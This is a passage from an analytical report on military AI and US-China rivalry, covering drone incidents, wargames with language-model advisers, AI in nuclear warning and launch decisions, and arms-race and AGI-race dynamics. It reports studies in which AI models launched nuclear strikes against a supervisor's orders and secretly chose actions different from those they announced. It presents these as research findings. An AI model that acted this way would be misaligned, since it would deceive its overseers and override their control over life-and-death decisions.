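Actual losses of drones are more reassuring about the risk of escalation. In December 2016 the Chinese navy seized an American underwater drone off the Philippines, and returned it five days later after the United States protested. In June 2019 Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone over the Gulf. President Trump approved air strikes and then called them off, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would be out of proportion to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft. In March 2023 a Russian fighter struck the propeller of an American Reaper drone over the Black Sea, and the drone crashed. The United States protested and resumed its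 flights.

In *Wargame of Drones* (2022), Erik Lin-Greenberg of MIT tested this pattern with wargames in which teams of security professionals responded to an attack on either a crewed or an uncrewed aircraft. Teams that lost a drone chose milder responses than teams that lost a crewed aircraft. The games are better evidence than the historical cases alone because the two versions were otherwise alike. Crewed incidents can also end peacefully, as one did in 2001 after a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane. The Chinese pilot died, but the two governments settled the matter in 11 days.

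The same restraint may encourage more attacks on drones. An Iranian commander said in 2019 that his forces could have hit a crewed American plane flying near the drone they shot down, but chose not to. If everyone expects drones to be acceptable targets, navies will probably destroy more of them, and each incident is another chance for a mistake.

An uncrewed aircraft that crosses a border can also provoke a serious fight. In February 2018 Israel shot down an Iranian drone that had entered from Syria, then bombed the vehicle controlling it. Syrian air defences brought down an Israeli F-16 during the raid, and Israel responded by striking about a dozen more targets. The fighting grew mainly out of what each side did after the drone was shot down, and it stopped within a day. Leaders might also take the loss of a drone much more seriously if it belonged to a force they were relying on to stop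 an invasion than if it were one surveillance aircraft among many.

### Wargames with AI advisers

A leader who has time to think may still get bad advice from AI. Since 2024, researchers have tested this by putting large language models, the type of AI behind ChatGPT, in charge of imaginary countries or asking them to advise real ones.

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues simulated eight imaginary nations interacting over 14 turns, with the same language model playing all of them. Each turn, the model chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear attack. The researchers ran each set-up ten times with each of five models. Every model escalated at first, sometimes in sudden jumps. Nuclear attacks made up at most about 0.2% of the ordinary commercial models' actions, and GPT-4 and Claude 2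 launched none. A version of GPT-4 without safety training used nuclear weapons in about 7% of its actions.

The scoring affects which model looks most dangerous. Rivera and colleagues gave a nuclear action 60 points, a non-violent escalation 12 and a de-escalation minus 2, then added up each nation's points. In the scenario that began peacefully, GPT-4 averaged 9.8 points without using violence. Llama 2 used violence and occasionally nuclear weapons but averaged only 4.4, because it took far fewer actions.

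Lamparth and colleagues also had three OpenAI models simulate the teams in their Taiwan game. GPT-4 chose 10 of the 21 actions about as often as the experts did, and GPT-3.5 did so for 16. But GPT-3.5 became more likely to fire on Chinese vessels when the instructions included the president's priorities of protecting American lives, limiting damage to the ships and avoiding escalation. Describing every team member as a "strict pacifist" or an "aggressive sociopath" made no significant difference, so the models were poor substitutes for particular people.

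Companies have since replaced all of these models, but better reasoning has not removed the problem. Fujimoto and Benz cite a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues that found catastrophic choices in 12 newer models, including launching nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports 21 games in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played rival nuclear powers. Each turn, the models announced an action and could then secretly choose a different one. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of games. No model chose any of the eight available concessions. After a nuclear threat or attack, the opponent backed down only about a quarter of the time.

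Deadlines changed how GPT-5.2 played. It lost all four of its open-ended games against the other models and rarely used nuclear weapons in them. In games with a fixed end, it won six out of eight and used nuclear weapons every time. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it deliberately in one case. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose a lower level of escalation, which the game's random accidents raised to all-out war.

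In other tests, current models seemed less aggressive. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, collected about 380,000 multiple-choice answers from eight American and Chinese models. In crisis scenarios, the models recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2% of answers, though the share recommending either a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% to 23%. Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, compared six models with student teams in four simulations, including one on the United States, China and Taiwan. The models mostly justified their choices in terms of cooperation and stability. They chose the same action as the students 25–54% of the time in the first round, but only 16–33% in the second. Both students and models chose more severe actions as the crises went on.

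### How much depends on the rules and the wording

The rules of Payne's game help explain his results. Each turn, the side that escalated more gained territory in proportion to the difference in escalation, and a side with a large enough territorial lead won. A concession would therefore usually have brought a model closer to defeat. All-out nuclear war counted as mutual destruction only if both sides chose it on the same turn. Payne suggests that training may have made the models avoid concessions, but they may simply have been choosing moves that would help them win.

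In one strategy-game test, the outcome depended partly on the rules. In *Age of LLM* (2026), all 18 matches between models ended in nuclear victory under early rules that made conquest by conventional forces harder. After the designers changed those rules, 28 of 36 matches ended in nuclear victory.

The wording of a prompt can matter even more. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models whether to launch a nuclear attack on an opponent that could not retaliate, in a game where launching always won. When neither side was ahead, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93% of English runs and 17% of Japanese ones. When its side was already winning, it launched in 40% of English runs, but in 93% when the prompt also included an instruction to reason in English. Several other models launched almost every time in every language.

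A model can give different advice even when the wording of the question is identical. Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times, and all five answers agreed on only 43% of the crisis prompts. In 24% of cases, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asked only once would not know whether the model would give the same answer again.

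These experiments don't measure how likely a real war is. The models have no voters, allies or relatives to lose, and human players in a wargame also know that nobody will die. Comparisons within one game are more useful than the raw rate of nuclear use. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) reports the results of 320 simple games. Two players who did not know when the game would end went to war 65% of the time. A known end date raised this to 100%, and letting the players exchange messages cut it to 42.5%. Chupilkin doesn't claim that states behave this way, but the deadline effect is consistent with Payne's results, and militaries could test for it before they rely on an AI adviser.

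### Better information and commanders' control

AI could also calm a crisis by showing leaders that no attack is coming. American fears of a "missile gap" faded after satellite photographs in 1961 showed that the Soviet Union had only a handful of intercontinental missiles. Software that sorts images quickly might show that Chinese ships are on an exercise and have not loaded troops, or that an American bomber has turned back. Such images calm leaders only if they are reassuring and leaders trust them. The same surveillance can frighten the side being watched, especially if it reveals where that side's missiles are.

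Commanders have their own reasons to avoid a flash war. Horowitz argued that militaries want weapons they can control, since a weapon that starts an unplanned battle can ruin their plans. For example, an autonomous boat that started the fighting early could spoil a surprise attack. The PLA's habit of centralised command gives it another reason for caution, even if some of its writers want machines to decide more.

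That reasoning is convincing for attacks, where a commander can usually wait, but less so for defence against incoming missiles, where waiting may mean losing a ship and its crew. The Patriot crews could use automatic fire for that reason, and warships have similar defences. Commanders are therefore most likely to give up control to automated systems close to their crewed ships, where a mistake would be hardest for the other side to overlook.

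## AI in nuclear warning and launch decisions

Nuclear command and control consists of the sensors, communications, people and rules that a government uses to order or withhold a nuclear strike. The United States and China have both said publicly that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and there is no public evidence that either has handed it to software. AI is coming into use at an earlier stage, in the software used to detect an attack and warn leaders.

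### From sensor to launch

Missile warning starts with satellites that detect the heat of a rocket engine, followed some minutes later by radars that track the missile. The American system is semi-automated, as Agahi (2026) explains in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*. Software detects and tracks possible launches, and operators interpret the results. AI could identify odd readings that point to a broken sensor, or compare the heat of a suspected launch with that of known missiles. In 2024 Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force that would use an object's speed, shape and altitude to rule out false missile tracks. China also has warning satellites and large radars, but it is not publicly known how much machine learning they use.

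In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit asked companies for software that would merge radar, satellite images, video and intelligence reports into alerts with a confidence score, ideally within two seconds of receiving the data. The alerts could go to an analyst or directly into automated systems. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) describes this as a missile-defence project, not part of nuclear command, but a nuclear warning centre could use much the same software.

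Officers then have to assess what the warning means, since a launch could be a test, a satellite, a conventional missile or the start of a nuclear war. Agahi doubts that AI would understand enough of the political background to tell which. In the 1980s, the Soviet Union used a computer program called VRYAN to estimate the risk of an American first strike. Its operators fed it mostly information that confirmed their fears, and its output contributed to a Soviet alert during a NATO exercise in 1983.

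Leaders could also use AI to estimate which forces would survive an attack and to draft possible responses. Fujimoto and Benz note that the Pentagon's strategy for a joint command network includes connecting the network to nuclear command. AI is central to how the network interprets information, so it could affect what a president is told in a nuclear crisis even if the nuclear system contains no AI. The PLA has asked companies for decision-support software, but any suggestion that China would use it for nuclear advice is conjecture.

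In the United States, the president can order a nuclear launch without anyone else's agreement. In China, the top party leadership almost certainly makes the decision, acting through the Central Military Commission, though the procedure is secret. Once a leader decides, crews receive an encoded order, check that it is genuine, and launch. Chinese crews would also have to fit warheads to any missiles that do not already carry them.

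At these last steps, AI might find working routes around damaged communications or detect intruders. Scharre and Depp (2026) report in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that the Pentagon is already bringing AI into the cybersecurity of nuclear command, but that nuclear uses are "taking a back seat" to planning, intelligence analysis and office work.

### How a human decision can mean little

A president with full authority over nuclear weapons can still have little control over their use if software selects the information and options the president sees. Suppose software filters out thousands of sensor readings as noise, combines the rest into one alert marked "95% confidence" and lists three responses. The president can choose any of them, but has only minutes to decide and no way to examine what the software left out, so in practice the decision is whether to trust the software.

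An AI chatbot's error nearly caused a clash between American and Chinese forces in 2026. An American intelligence report identified cargo on a Chinese ship in the Middle East as components for nuclear weapons, and American forces prepared to board it. Officials called off the operation after finding that an analyst's chatbot had misidentified the cargo, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), which relays a CNN report based on four anonymous sources. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) adds that aircraft were already in the air. People made every decision and caught the mistake, but they had more time to catch it than they would have if a missile were on the way.

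Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford's Hoover Institution, a former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad analysts have always hidden their uncertainty. AI makes it easier for them to feel confident while knowing less about where their information came from. This is a form of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too much and overlook problems it hasn't flagged.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, reports an experiment on automation bias with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States and China. Participants decided whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, received advice from either a human analyst or an AI system, and could then change their answer. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little about AI were the most likely to trust it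 too much, and this bias levelled off among those who knew the most. The participants were ordinary adults with nothing at stake, not missile-warning officers, but an officer who has taken a short course on a new system may well belong to the group that knows a little.

The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for turning the principle of human control into operational safeguards. One safeguard could be a separate team that assesses the raw data from at least one sensor without the software's help. Another could be a requirement that each alert list the evidence that no attack is under way. Both would take time, which is scarce if a submarine has fired from near the coast.

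### The false-alarm problem

As in the search for mobile launchers, most alarms from even a very accurate warning system can be false, because nuclear attacks are so rare. Suppose the chance of an attack on a given day is one in a million, the system catches 99% of attacks, and it raises a false alarm once in 100,000 days. Over a million days, it would give about one real alarm and ten false ones, so the chance that any one alarm is real is 0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 10), or about 9%.

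Catching 99.99% of attacks instead of 99% would barely change that figure. Reducing false alarms, as software like Northrop's is meant to do, would help much more.

| Chance of attack that day | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | Once in 100,000 days | 9% |
| 1 in a million | Once in a million days | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | Once in 100,000 days | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | Once in 1,000 days | 50% |

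The last two rows show what could happen in a severe crisis. If an attack is a thousand times more likely than in peacetime, an alarm that would probably have been false is almost certainly real. But a crisis may also bring jamming, unusual missile tests and damaged sensors, which could make false alarms more common. A confidence score is only as accurate as the software's estimates of the likelihood of an attack and the rate of false alarms, and no country has data from a real nuclear attack to check those estimates against.

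A rate of one false alarm in 100,000 days, or about 274 years, is an optimistic assumption. In November 1979, a training scenario on an American warning computer looked like a large Soviet attack, and in June 1980 a faulty chip produced another false warning. Officers dismissed both after other sensors detected no attack.

On 26 September 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, was on duty when a satellite system reported one American missile launch and then four more. Petrov judged it a false alarm and did not report an attack. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had registered on the satellites as rocket engines. Petrov later explained that a real American attack would have involved far more than five missiles, that the system was new, and that ground radars had not confirmed the launches.

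The small number of missiles was good evidence that the alarm was false. If only one real attack in a hundred would begin with five missiles, while nearly every false alarm would be that small, the 9% chance that the alarm is real drops to about 0.1%. Petrov could reasonably have started from a figure higher than 9%, because relations were unusually bad that month after a Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean airliner. Reporting an attack would not necessarily have led to a launch, because senior officers would also have looked for confirmation from the radars.

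A modern program trained on images of sunlit clouds would probably have rejected the 1983 Soviet false alarm, but it might do no better than the Soviet software on an alarm whose cause was missing from its training data. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, succeeded by thinking about how a war would start as well as about the sensors. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) lists the danger that the next officer in his position will simply trust the machine.

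### American rules on human control

The United States has no general rule requiring a person in the loop for autonomous weapons, but it has one for nuclear weapons. Under the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, it keeps a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the rule to the warnings and advice that come before the decision. But the review did not list which actions are critical, so it is unclear whether the rule covers a program that discards weak radar signals.

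Congress put a narrower version into law in the defence policy act for 2025. Under the act, it is American policy that AI should not compromise the checks that an order is genuine, or the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decision requires positive human action. This is a statement of policy with no penalty or testing requirement. It also does little to prevent a launch if a president acts on a bad warning, because people would still carry out the order.

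US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, wants to use more AI. General Anthony Cotton, then its commander, said in October 2024 that AI would give leaders an advantage in making decisions and strengthen deterrence, but he stressed the need for a human decision, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New STRATCOM Boss Stresses Deterrence in 'Tech-Saturated' World*. Salem's *STRATCOM* reports that Cotton's successor, Admiral Richard Correll, has described integrating AI as part of a modernisation effort that also covers nuclear command and control.

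GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander* quotes Correll as saying that the first country to harness AI responsibly for sensing, planning and command "will have a profound, possibly existential advantage". In the same remarks, Correll called for developing AI in ways that preserve human judgment and reduce the risk of miscalculation. Pursuing the advantage is compatible with these goals if AI gives officers more time to think, but not if commanders use the time saved to demand faster decisions, as American leaders did with target lists in the war on Iran.

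### China's move towards launch on warning

Launch on warning means firing missiles after sensors report an attack but before it lands. The United States has long kept this option. For most of its nuclear history, China planned to absorb an attack and then retaliate. The Pentagon believes China is now moving towards launch on warning, which it says the PLA calls "early warning counterstrike".

Much of the evidence concerns equipment. President Vladimir Putin said in 2019 that Russia was helping China build a missile-warning system. In its December 2025 report on the Chinese military, the Pentagon said China's satellites could reportedly detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre within three to four minutes. China's new silos hold solid-fuelled missiles, which crews can fire quickly because they don't have to fuel them first. A 2021 Pentagon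 report described exercises in which PLA forces practised launching on warning.

The 2013 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, from the PLA's Academy of Military Science, allows for retaliation after China has confirmed an enemy nuclear launch but before the warheads arrive.

China stores warheads separately from missiles, which is the strongest evidence against a full launch-on-warning posture, because China cannot retaliate within a few minutes using missiles that have no warheads. It may therefore be building the ability to launch on warning but planning to use it only in a crisis, or only for some silos.

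China has pledged since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first. *The Science of Military Strategy* treats launch on warning as consistent with that pledge, since the enemy would already have fired. That is reasonable if the warning is right, but if China launched on a false warning, it would break its pledge while believing it had kept it. A conventional attack could also look like a nuclear one, because a satellite that detects a missile's rocket engine can't detect whether its warhead is nuclear.

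Chinese leaders would have little time to check a warning. An American land-based missile would arrive in 30 minutes. If the alert takes four minutes and ordering and carrying out a launch takes ten, they would have about 16 minutes to decide. A submarine-launched missile that arrives in 10 to 15 minutes would leave them a minute at most. Such deadlines increase the appeal of software designed to give a quick answer. China's operators, like the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov in 1983, would be relying on a fairly new system with no record in war.

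### Perimeter and guaranteed retaliation

Some strategists think automation could prevent nuclear war by guaranteeing retaliation. A surprise attack might kill a country's leaders or cut their communications before they could respond. If a machine ensured retaliation anyway, a rival would gain nothing from such an attack. The country's leaders could also wait out a doubtful warning, since they would no longer risk losing the chance to retaliate.

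In the 1980s, the Soviet Union built a semi-automatic nuclear launch system called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand". Once someone switched it on, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If it detected them and could not communicate with the leadership, it would pass the authority to launch to an officer in a protected bunker, who would make the final choice.

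Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in 2019 that the United States might need an automated response system based on AI, because hypersonic missiles and stealthy cruise missiles were leaving leaders too little time to respond. But the United States already has airborne command posts and submarines that can survive a first strike and retaliate. It could also arrange in advance for others to take over if the president died. These options do much of what the Soviet Perimeter system was meant to do, without relying on a computer's assessment.

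The argument applies better to China, because its submarines are a weak reserve and a first strike on its leadership could be more effective. There is no public evidence that China has such a system, and one would be hard to reconcile with the Communist Party's insistence on keeping central control of its weapons.

Automated retaliation also has to work correctly the first time, and its designers would have no real nuclear war to test it on. A nuclear accident or a terrorist bomb, combined with a communications failure, might register as an attack. Such a system can deter a rival only if the rival knows about it, and the Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret. Probably the best argument for Perimeter is that it could still have reassured Soviet leaders that they had time to wait. That benefit depends on Perimeter waiting for explosions, because a machine that launched on warning would give leaders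 no extra time and would still carry the risk of error.

### Whether automated threats work

Automation could also make a nuclear threat more believable. A leader who threatens to start a nuclear war may be bluffing, because carrying out the threat could be suicidal. A computer programmed to launch would do so regardless of that risk. Schelling compared this kind of commitment to a driver in a game of chicken throwing the steering wheel out of the car, so that only the other driver can swerve.

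Schwartz and Horowitz tested this in three experiments in Britain. Participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and had warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces. In one version, Putin explicitly threatened a nuclear attack but kept control of the decision. In another, an AI system would launch nuclear weapons automatically if it detected NATO using missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces.

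Among 800 members of the public, the automated threat raised the estimated chance of Russian nuclear use by about 12 percentage points, and of an accidental launch by about 13, compared with the explicit threat under Putin's control. The share who strongly opposed crossing the line rose from 10.9% to 20%. A second experiment, with about 1,060 people, left out a sentence stressing that a computer would make the final decision. The automated threat was still more believable, but its effect on people's willingness to defy it was no longer statistically significant.

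The third experiment, with 117 members of the British Parliament, had different results. The members put the chance of nuclear use at about 39% whether or not the threat was automated, and saw no significant difference in the risk of accidents. Yet their support for crossing the line was about nine points lower when the threat was automated. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest the members may have felt less certain about a machine they could not bargain with, or thought backing down would be easier to justify to voters.

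The results suggest that a reckless government could have a reason to automate, but the case is weaker than the first experiment implies. In every version, British and American intelligence had confirmed Putin's order. In the automated version, they had also confirmed that the system was on. A real government might not believe the threat, or might think someone had kept an off switch. The experiments also measured what people feared, so they can't show how often an automated system would launch by mistake.

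### Hacking and forged data

An attacker might be able to cause a nuclear crisis by feeding false data to a warning system, without breaking into a launch system. The false data could make the warning system report an attack that isn't happening or miss a real one. AI that combines many sources could incorporate one forged input into an assessment that looks well supported. Keeping a system off the internet reduces the risk but does not eliminate it. Stuxnet, a program widely attributed to the United States and Israel, damaged equipment at an Iranian nuclear plant that was not connected to the internet.

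Schwartz and Horowitz describe wargames by Schneider and colleagues in which many teams that could exploit a weakness in their opponent's nuclear command system did so. In one scenario, between 11% and 21% of the teams with that ability also launched a nuclear attack. A government that finds intruders in its nuclear network might fear that it is about to lose the ability to retaliate, even if the intruders are only spying.

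## Whether the rivalry feeds itself

An arms race is a competition in which two rivals build up weapons unusually fast, each largely because the other is doing so. Armed forces that replace old equipment at a steady pace are only modernising, even if they watch each other closely. Commercial competition is also different, since Nvidia and Huawei would compete for customers even without a military rivalry between their countries. The distinction matters for policy because American restraint could slow Chinese weapons purchases if American purchases are causing them, but would change little if each country is buying for its own reasons.

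### The security dilemma

The usual explanation for arms races is the security dilemma, a term the political scientist John Herz coined in 1950. A state buys weapons to protect itself, but its neighbours can't be sure it won't use them to attack, so they buy more too. The first state ends up no safer and has less money. Robert Jervis added in 1978 that the dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when nobody can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones.

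AI-enabled weapons are hard to classify as defensive or offensive. Software that helps Taiwan find landing craft could also help an invader find Taiwan's missile launchers. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. Two governments could therefore look at the same programmes and each conclude that it was falling behind, or each conclude that it would win a war.

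### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist and Quaker, put this idea into equations between the world wars. If *x* and *y* are the two sides' yearly spending, then:

d*x*/d*t* = *ky* − *ax* + *g*

d*y*/d*t* = *lx* − *by* + *h*

Each side's spending rises in response to its rival's and falls as the burden of its own spending grows. The coefficients *k* and *l* measure the strength of the first effect, and *a* and *b* measure the strength of the second. The terms *g* and *h* cover everything else that drives spending, such as old grievances or ambition.

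Suppose both burden coefficients are 1 and both bases are 10. If each side matches half of the other's spending on top of its base, both settle at 20. If each matches nine-tenths, both settle at 100, of which 90 is reaction to the rival. If each matches all of it, spending never settles, and two sides that start level each increase their spending by 10 a year indefinitely.

If one side answers nine-tenths of its rival's spending and the other answers only half, the first settles at about 35 and the second at about 27. A country that reacts less strongly can therefore greatly reduce its rival's spending as well as its own, even if the rival reacts as strongly as before.

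A short record cannot show which case applies. Two sides that start at 10 would each be spending about 26 after two years if they answer nine-tenths, and 30 if they answer everything. Parallel growth is also poor evidence of reaction, because two countries with growing economies can both spend more on defence while ignoring each other. Richardson got a close fit to the budgets of Europe's two alliances from 1909 to 1913, but he had only four yearly changes to fit. Later researchers had less success with the Cold War, when each superpower's budget often followed its own previous budget more closely than the rival's.

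China's recent budgets do not look like a quick reaction to American moves. Its announced defence spending grew by 7% to 7.2% in each of the five years to 2026, a period in which the United States announced Replicator and tightened its chip controls. But the PLA could have moved money towards AI within that total, and the total omits some military spending. The budget due in March 2027 will be a better test of whether China is reacting, because it will be the first since the Pentagon published its very large request for drones and computing.

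### What each side gives as its reason

Over decades, the documents show more clearly that each country has responded to the other's military advances. Chinese officers studied the American victory over Iraq in 1991, and China built up its precision missiles. The Pentagon cited the spread of such weapons as a reason for the Third Offset, its 2014 push into AI and robotics. According to the Hoover Institution, American ideas and programmes of that period "evidently intensified" China's own search for new military technology. China's 2019 defence white paper accused the United States of seeking absolute military superiority and warned that the PLA risked falling a technological generation behind.

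Demonstrations of drone swarms seem to fit the same pattern. In October 2016 American fighter jets released 103 small drones in a test, and in June 2017 the Chinese state company CETC flew 119. The timing suggests imitation but does not prove it, since CETC had already flown 67 drones in 2016.

The case that Replicator set off Chinese purchases is weaker. By the time the Pentagon announced it in August 2023, Chinese engineers had been flying drone swarms for years and had tested launching them from a truck. Replicator can't have started that work, though it could have added urgency.

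American officials presented Replicator as a response to the size of China's forces. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all mental work at least as well as the best people. Probasco and colleagues concluded from the PLA's requests for AI that Washington must respond with investments in deception, resilience and ways to counter China's sensors. This is a direct case of action and reaction, because the requests are already a reason for the United States to spend, whether or not they produced anything that works.

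The stated reasons for investing in these weapons are weaker evidence than they seem, because citing a dangerous rival helps secure funding. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024) reports widespread American worry about falling behind, but also stresses that it is hard to establish where each military stands. The worry can therefore persist whether or not it is justified.

### Causes at home

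Companies benefit from talk of a race with China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that the race has become a central argument against regulating AI in the United States, and that policymakers in China use the same argument. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite OpenAI's argument that restrictions on training models with copyrighted material would hurt America's chances against China. OpenAI's obvious commercial interest doesn't make its claim false, and winning an exemption from copyright rules is very different from selling a weapon.

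Armed services also compete for money. During the "missile gap" scare around 1960, the US Air Force, which would operate the new American missiles, estimated a much larger Soviet missile force than the Army and Navy did. A new command for autonomous warfare would similarly benefit from a high estimate of China's drone fleet.

Wars elsewhere affect both countries at once. The war in Ukraine showed every military that cheap drones matter, so the United States and China would probably both be buying more of them even if they were on good terms. Kempkey and colleagues think smaller wars are likely to speed up competition in military AI by showing what works, and they describe a network through which China, Russia, Iran and North Korea already share what they learn. In Richardson's terms, a war like the one in Ukraine raises both countries' bases, and their reactions to each other then multiply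 the increase.

China also has political reasons to want military AI. Nouwens's *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* discusses AI-enabled command as a way to overcome potential disloyalty in the PLA. A leader who distrusts generals would want such a system regardless of what the United States was building.

Patrick Cronin and Pinshan Lai of the Hudson Institute, as summarised by the Ukrainian site Hvylya, argue that China's military AI programme serves mainly to make the whole country more resilient by protecting supply chains from sanctions, upgrading industry and shaping global standards. They see the PLA as a kind of insurance, and argue that the more secure and advanced China becomes, the more it would lose by fighting.

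This reading fits China's spending on chips and batteries better than its spending on landing equipment. It also doesn't remove the rivalry. China wants protection from sanctions largely because the United States has imposed some, so it is still reacting to the United States, though to economic pressure rather than to drones. Insurance that works by deterring American intervention would also look to Taiwan much like preparation for an attack.

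### The dispute over the label

In CNAS's *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Paul Scharre argues that "arms race" is the wrong name for this rivalry because AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, not a weapon like a missile. The countries that industrialised early gained military power mostly by becoming richer. From 1830 to 1890, output per person more than doubled in Britain and Germany but rose only 7% in Russia. On this view, the country that gains most from AI could be the one that uses it best in factories and offices.

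Spending also supported Scharre's case, at least until recently. In a later interview with the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre put AI at roughly 1% of the American defence budget and described an "adoption competition" between organisations. The 2027 request would raise that share, with about 4% of the total going to AI and joint command systems alone and nearly 8% once drones are included, but Congress has granted little of it so far.

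Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works and found that researchers tend to reject the label "arms race" for AI as a whole but accept that the wider competition could include an arms race in military AI. This distinction is sensible because the term plausibly describes competition in drone swarms but fits competition in chatbots poorly.

Scharre argues in the same article that haste can be dangerous even if spending never rises, and CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019) had already warned that talk of a race creates its own risks. A military that fears losing may cut testing from a year to three months, which would appear in the budget as a saving, if it appeared at all. Hegseth treated slowness as the greater danger in his 2026 AI strategy, which is good evidence that this pressure is real.

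In one model in Hatz's review, investment in safety can increase the overall risk because it encourages competitors to deploy less mature systems sooner. The competition is especially dangerous in that model when competitors are closely matched, as American and Chinese AI companies roughly are.

### Whether a lead in AI could be decisive

A drone race might be wasteful, but neither side expects to win it outright. The most advanced AI could be different if it gave one country what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for complete world domination. The case for racing to get there first has four premises:

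1. Companies will soon build AGI.
2. AGI will then do AI research itself, so a small lead will quickly become a large one.
3. The leader can turn that lead into military dominance before anyone catches up.
4. The rival is racing too, so a country that holds back will lose.

The first premise is no longer easy to dismiss. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, the combined forecast was a 50% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047, and Rendall and colleagues note that many now expect AGI within a decade. They also see AI coding agents' work in AI engineering as a possible early stage of what the second premise describes. But a large lead may be hard to keep. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that rivals can copy a model by training on its answers, or steal it, and that no leading company can yet reliably stop a well-resourced state from doing so.

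They are also sceptical of the third premise, because military strength still depends on large numbers of weapons and AI can't quickly build the factories to make them. Nuclear weapons are a further obstacle, since even a very effective first strike would probably leave the rival able to retaliate. By contrast, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), writing from the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory, argue in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* that AI could make certain breakthroughs far cheaper. They estimate that AI agents could generate and test a thousand new ways to factor large numbers, a route to breaking codes, for a few hundred dollars. As of November 2025, they knew of no AI breakthrough that threatened American military superiority, but a country that made one would keep it secret.

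The fourth premise looks weakest. Rendall and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that China did not yet seem bent on racing to superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person. Its companies also give away many of their best models, which a country pursuing world domination would be unlikely to do. But the United States could make the premise true by racing, if that convinced Beijing that it had to compete.

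Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out the choice as a game between two countries, with invented payoffs whose order matters more than their size.

| Payoff to one country | Both hold back | It races alone | Only its rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As supporters of racing see it | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| After the objections | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

In the first row, racing is better whatever the rival does. In the second row, the payoff when both race is lower because haste makes accidents, war and loss of control over the AI more likely. The payoff for racing alone is also lower, because dominance is uncertain. Racing still never does worse than holding back, so the case for restraint also needs the two philosophers' other claims, that racing provokes the rival and that cooperation brings benefits of its own. If those benefits raised the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 4, a country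 should hold back whenever it thought its rival was more likely than not to do the same.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains why such a race could be less stable than nuclear deterrence. Let *V* be the value of disarming a nuclear rival, *π* the chance that a first strike succeeds, *D* the damage from retaliation if it fails, and *I* the cost of mounting the attack. Striking is worthwhile only if *V* is greater than (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*)/*π*. With invented values of 10 for *I*, 1,000 for *D* and 50% for *π*, *V* must be greater than 1,020. Without retaliation, it only has to be greater than 20. The paper treats an AGI race as a case without retaliation because it assumes that the winner dominates the loser in every field. This is an extreme case, since a loser whose nuclear missiles survived could still threaten the winner's cities.

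### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) as a substitute for the missing retaliation. They expect states to sabotage any rival project that seems close to dominance, first covertly, then with open cyberattacks, and as a last resort by bombing data centres. If every government expects this, all should be deterred from seeking dominance alone.

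Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, breaks the prediction into three premises, with China as the saboteur. China must expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless (which Delaney thinks is 70% likely), it must then delay the American project by at least six months (60%), and the United States must back down rather than risk a world war (60%). Multiplying these gives about 25%. The figures are one researcher's judgment, but they show that a prediction can be unlikely even when each step it depends on is fairly likely.

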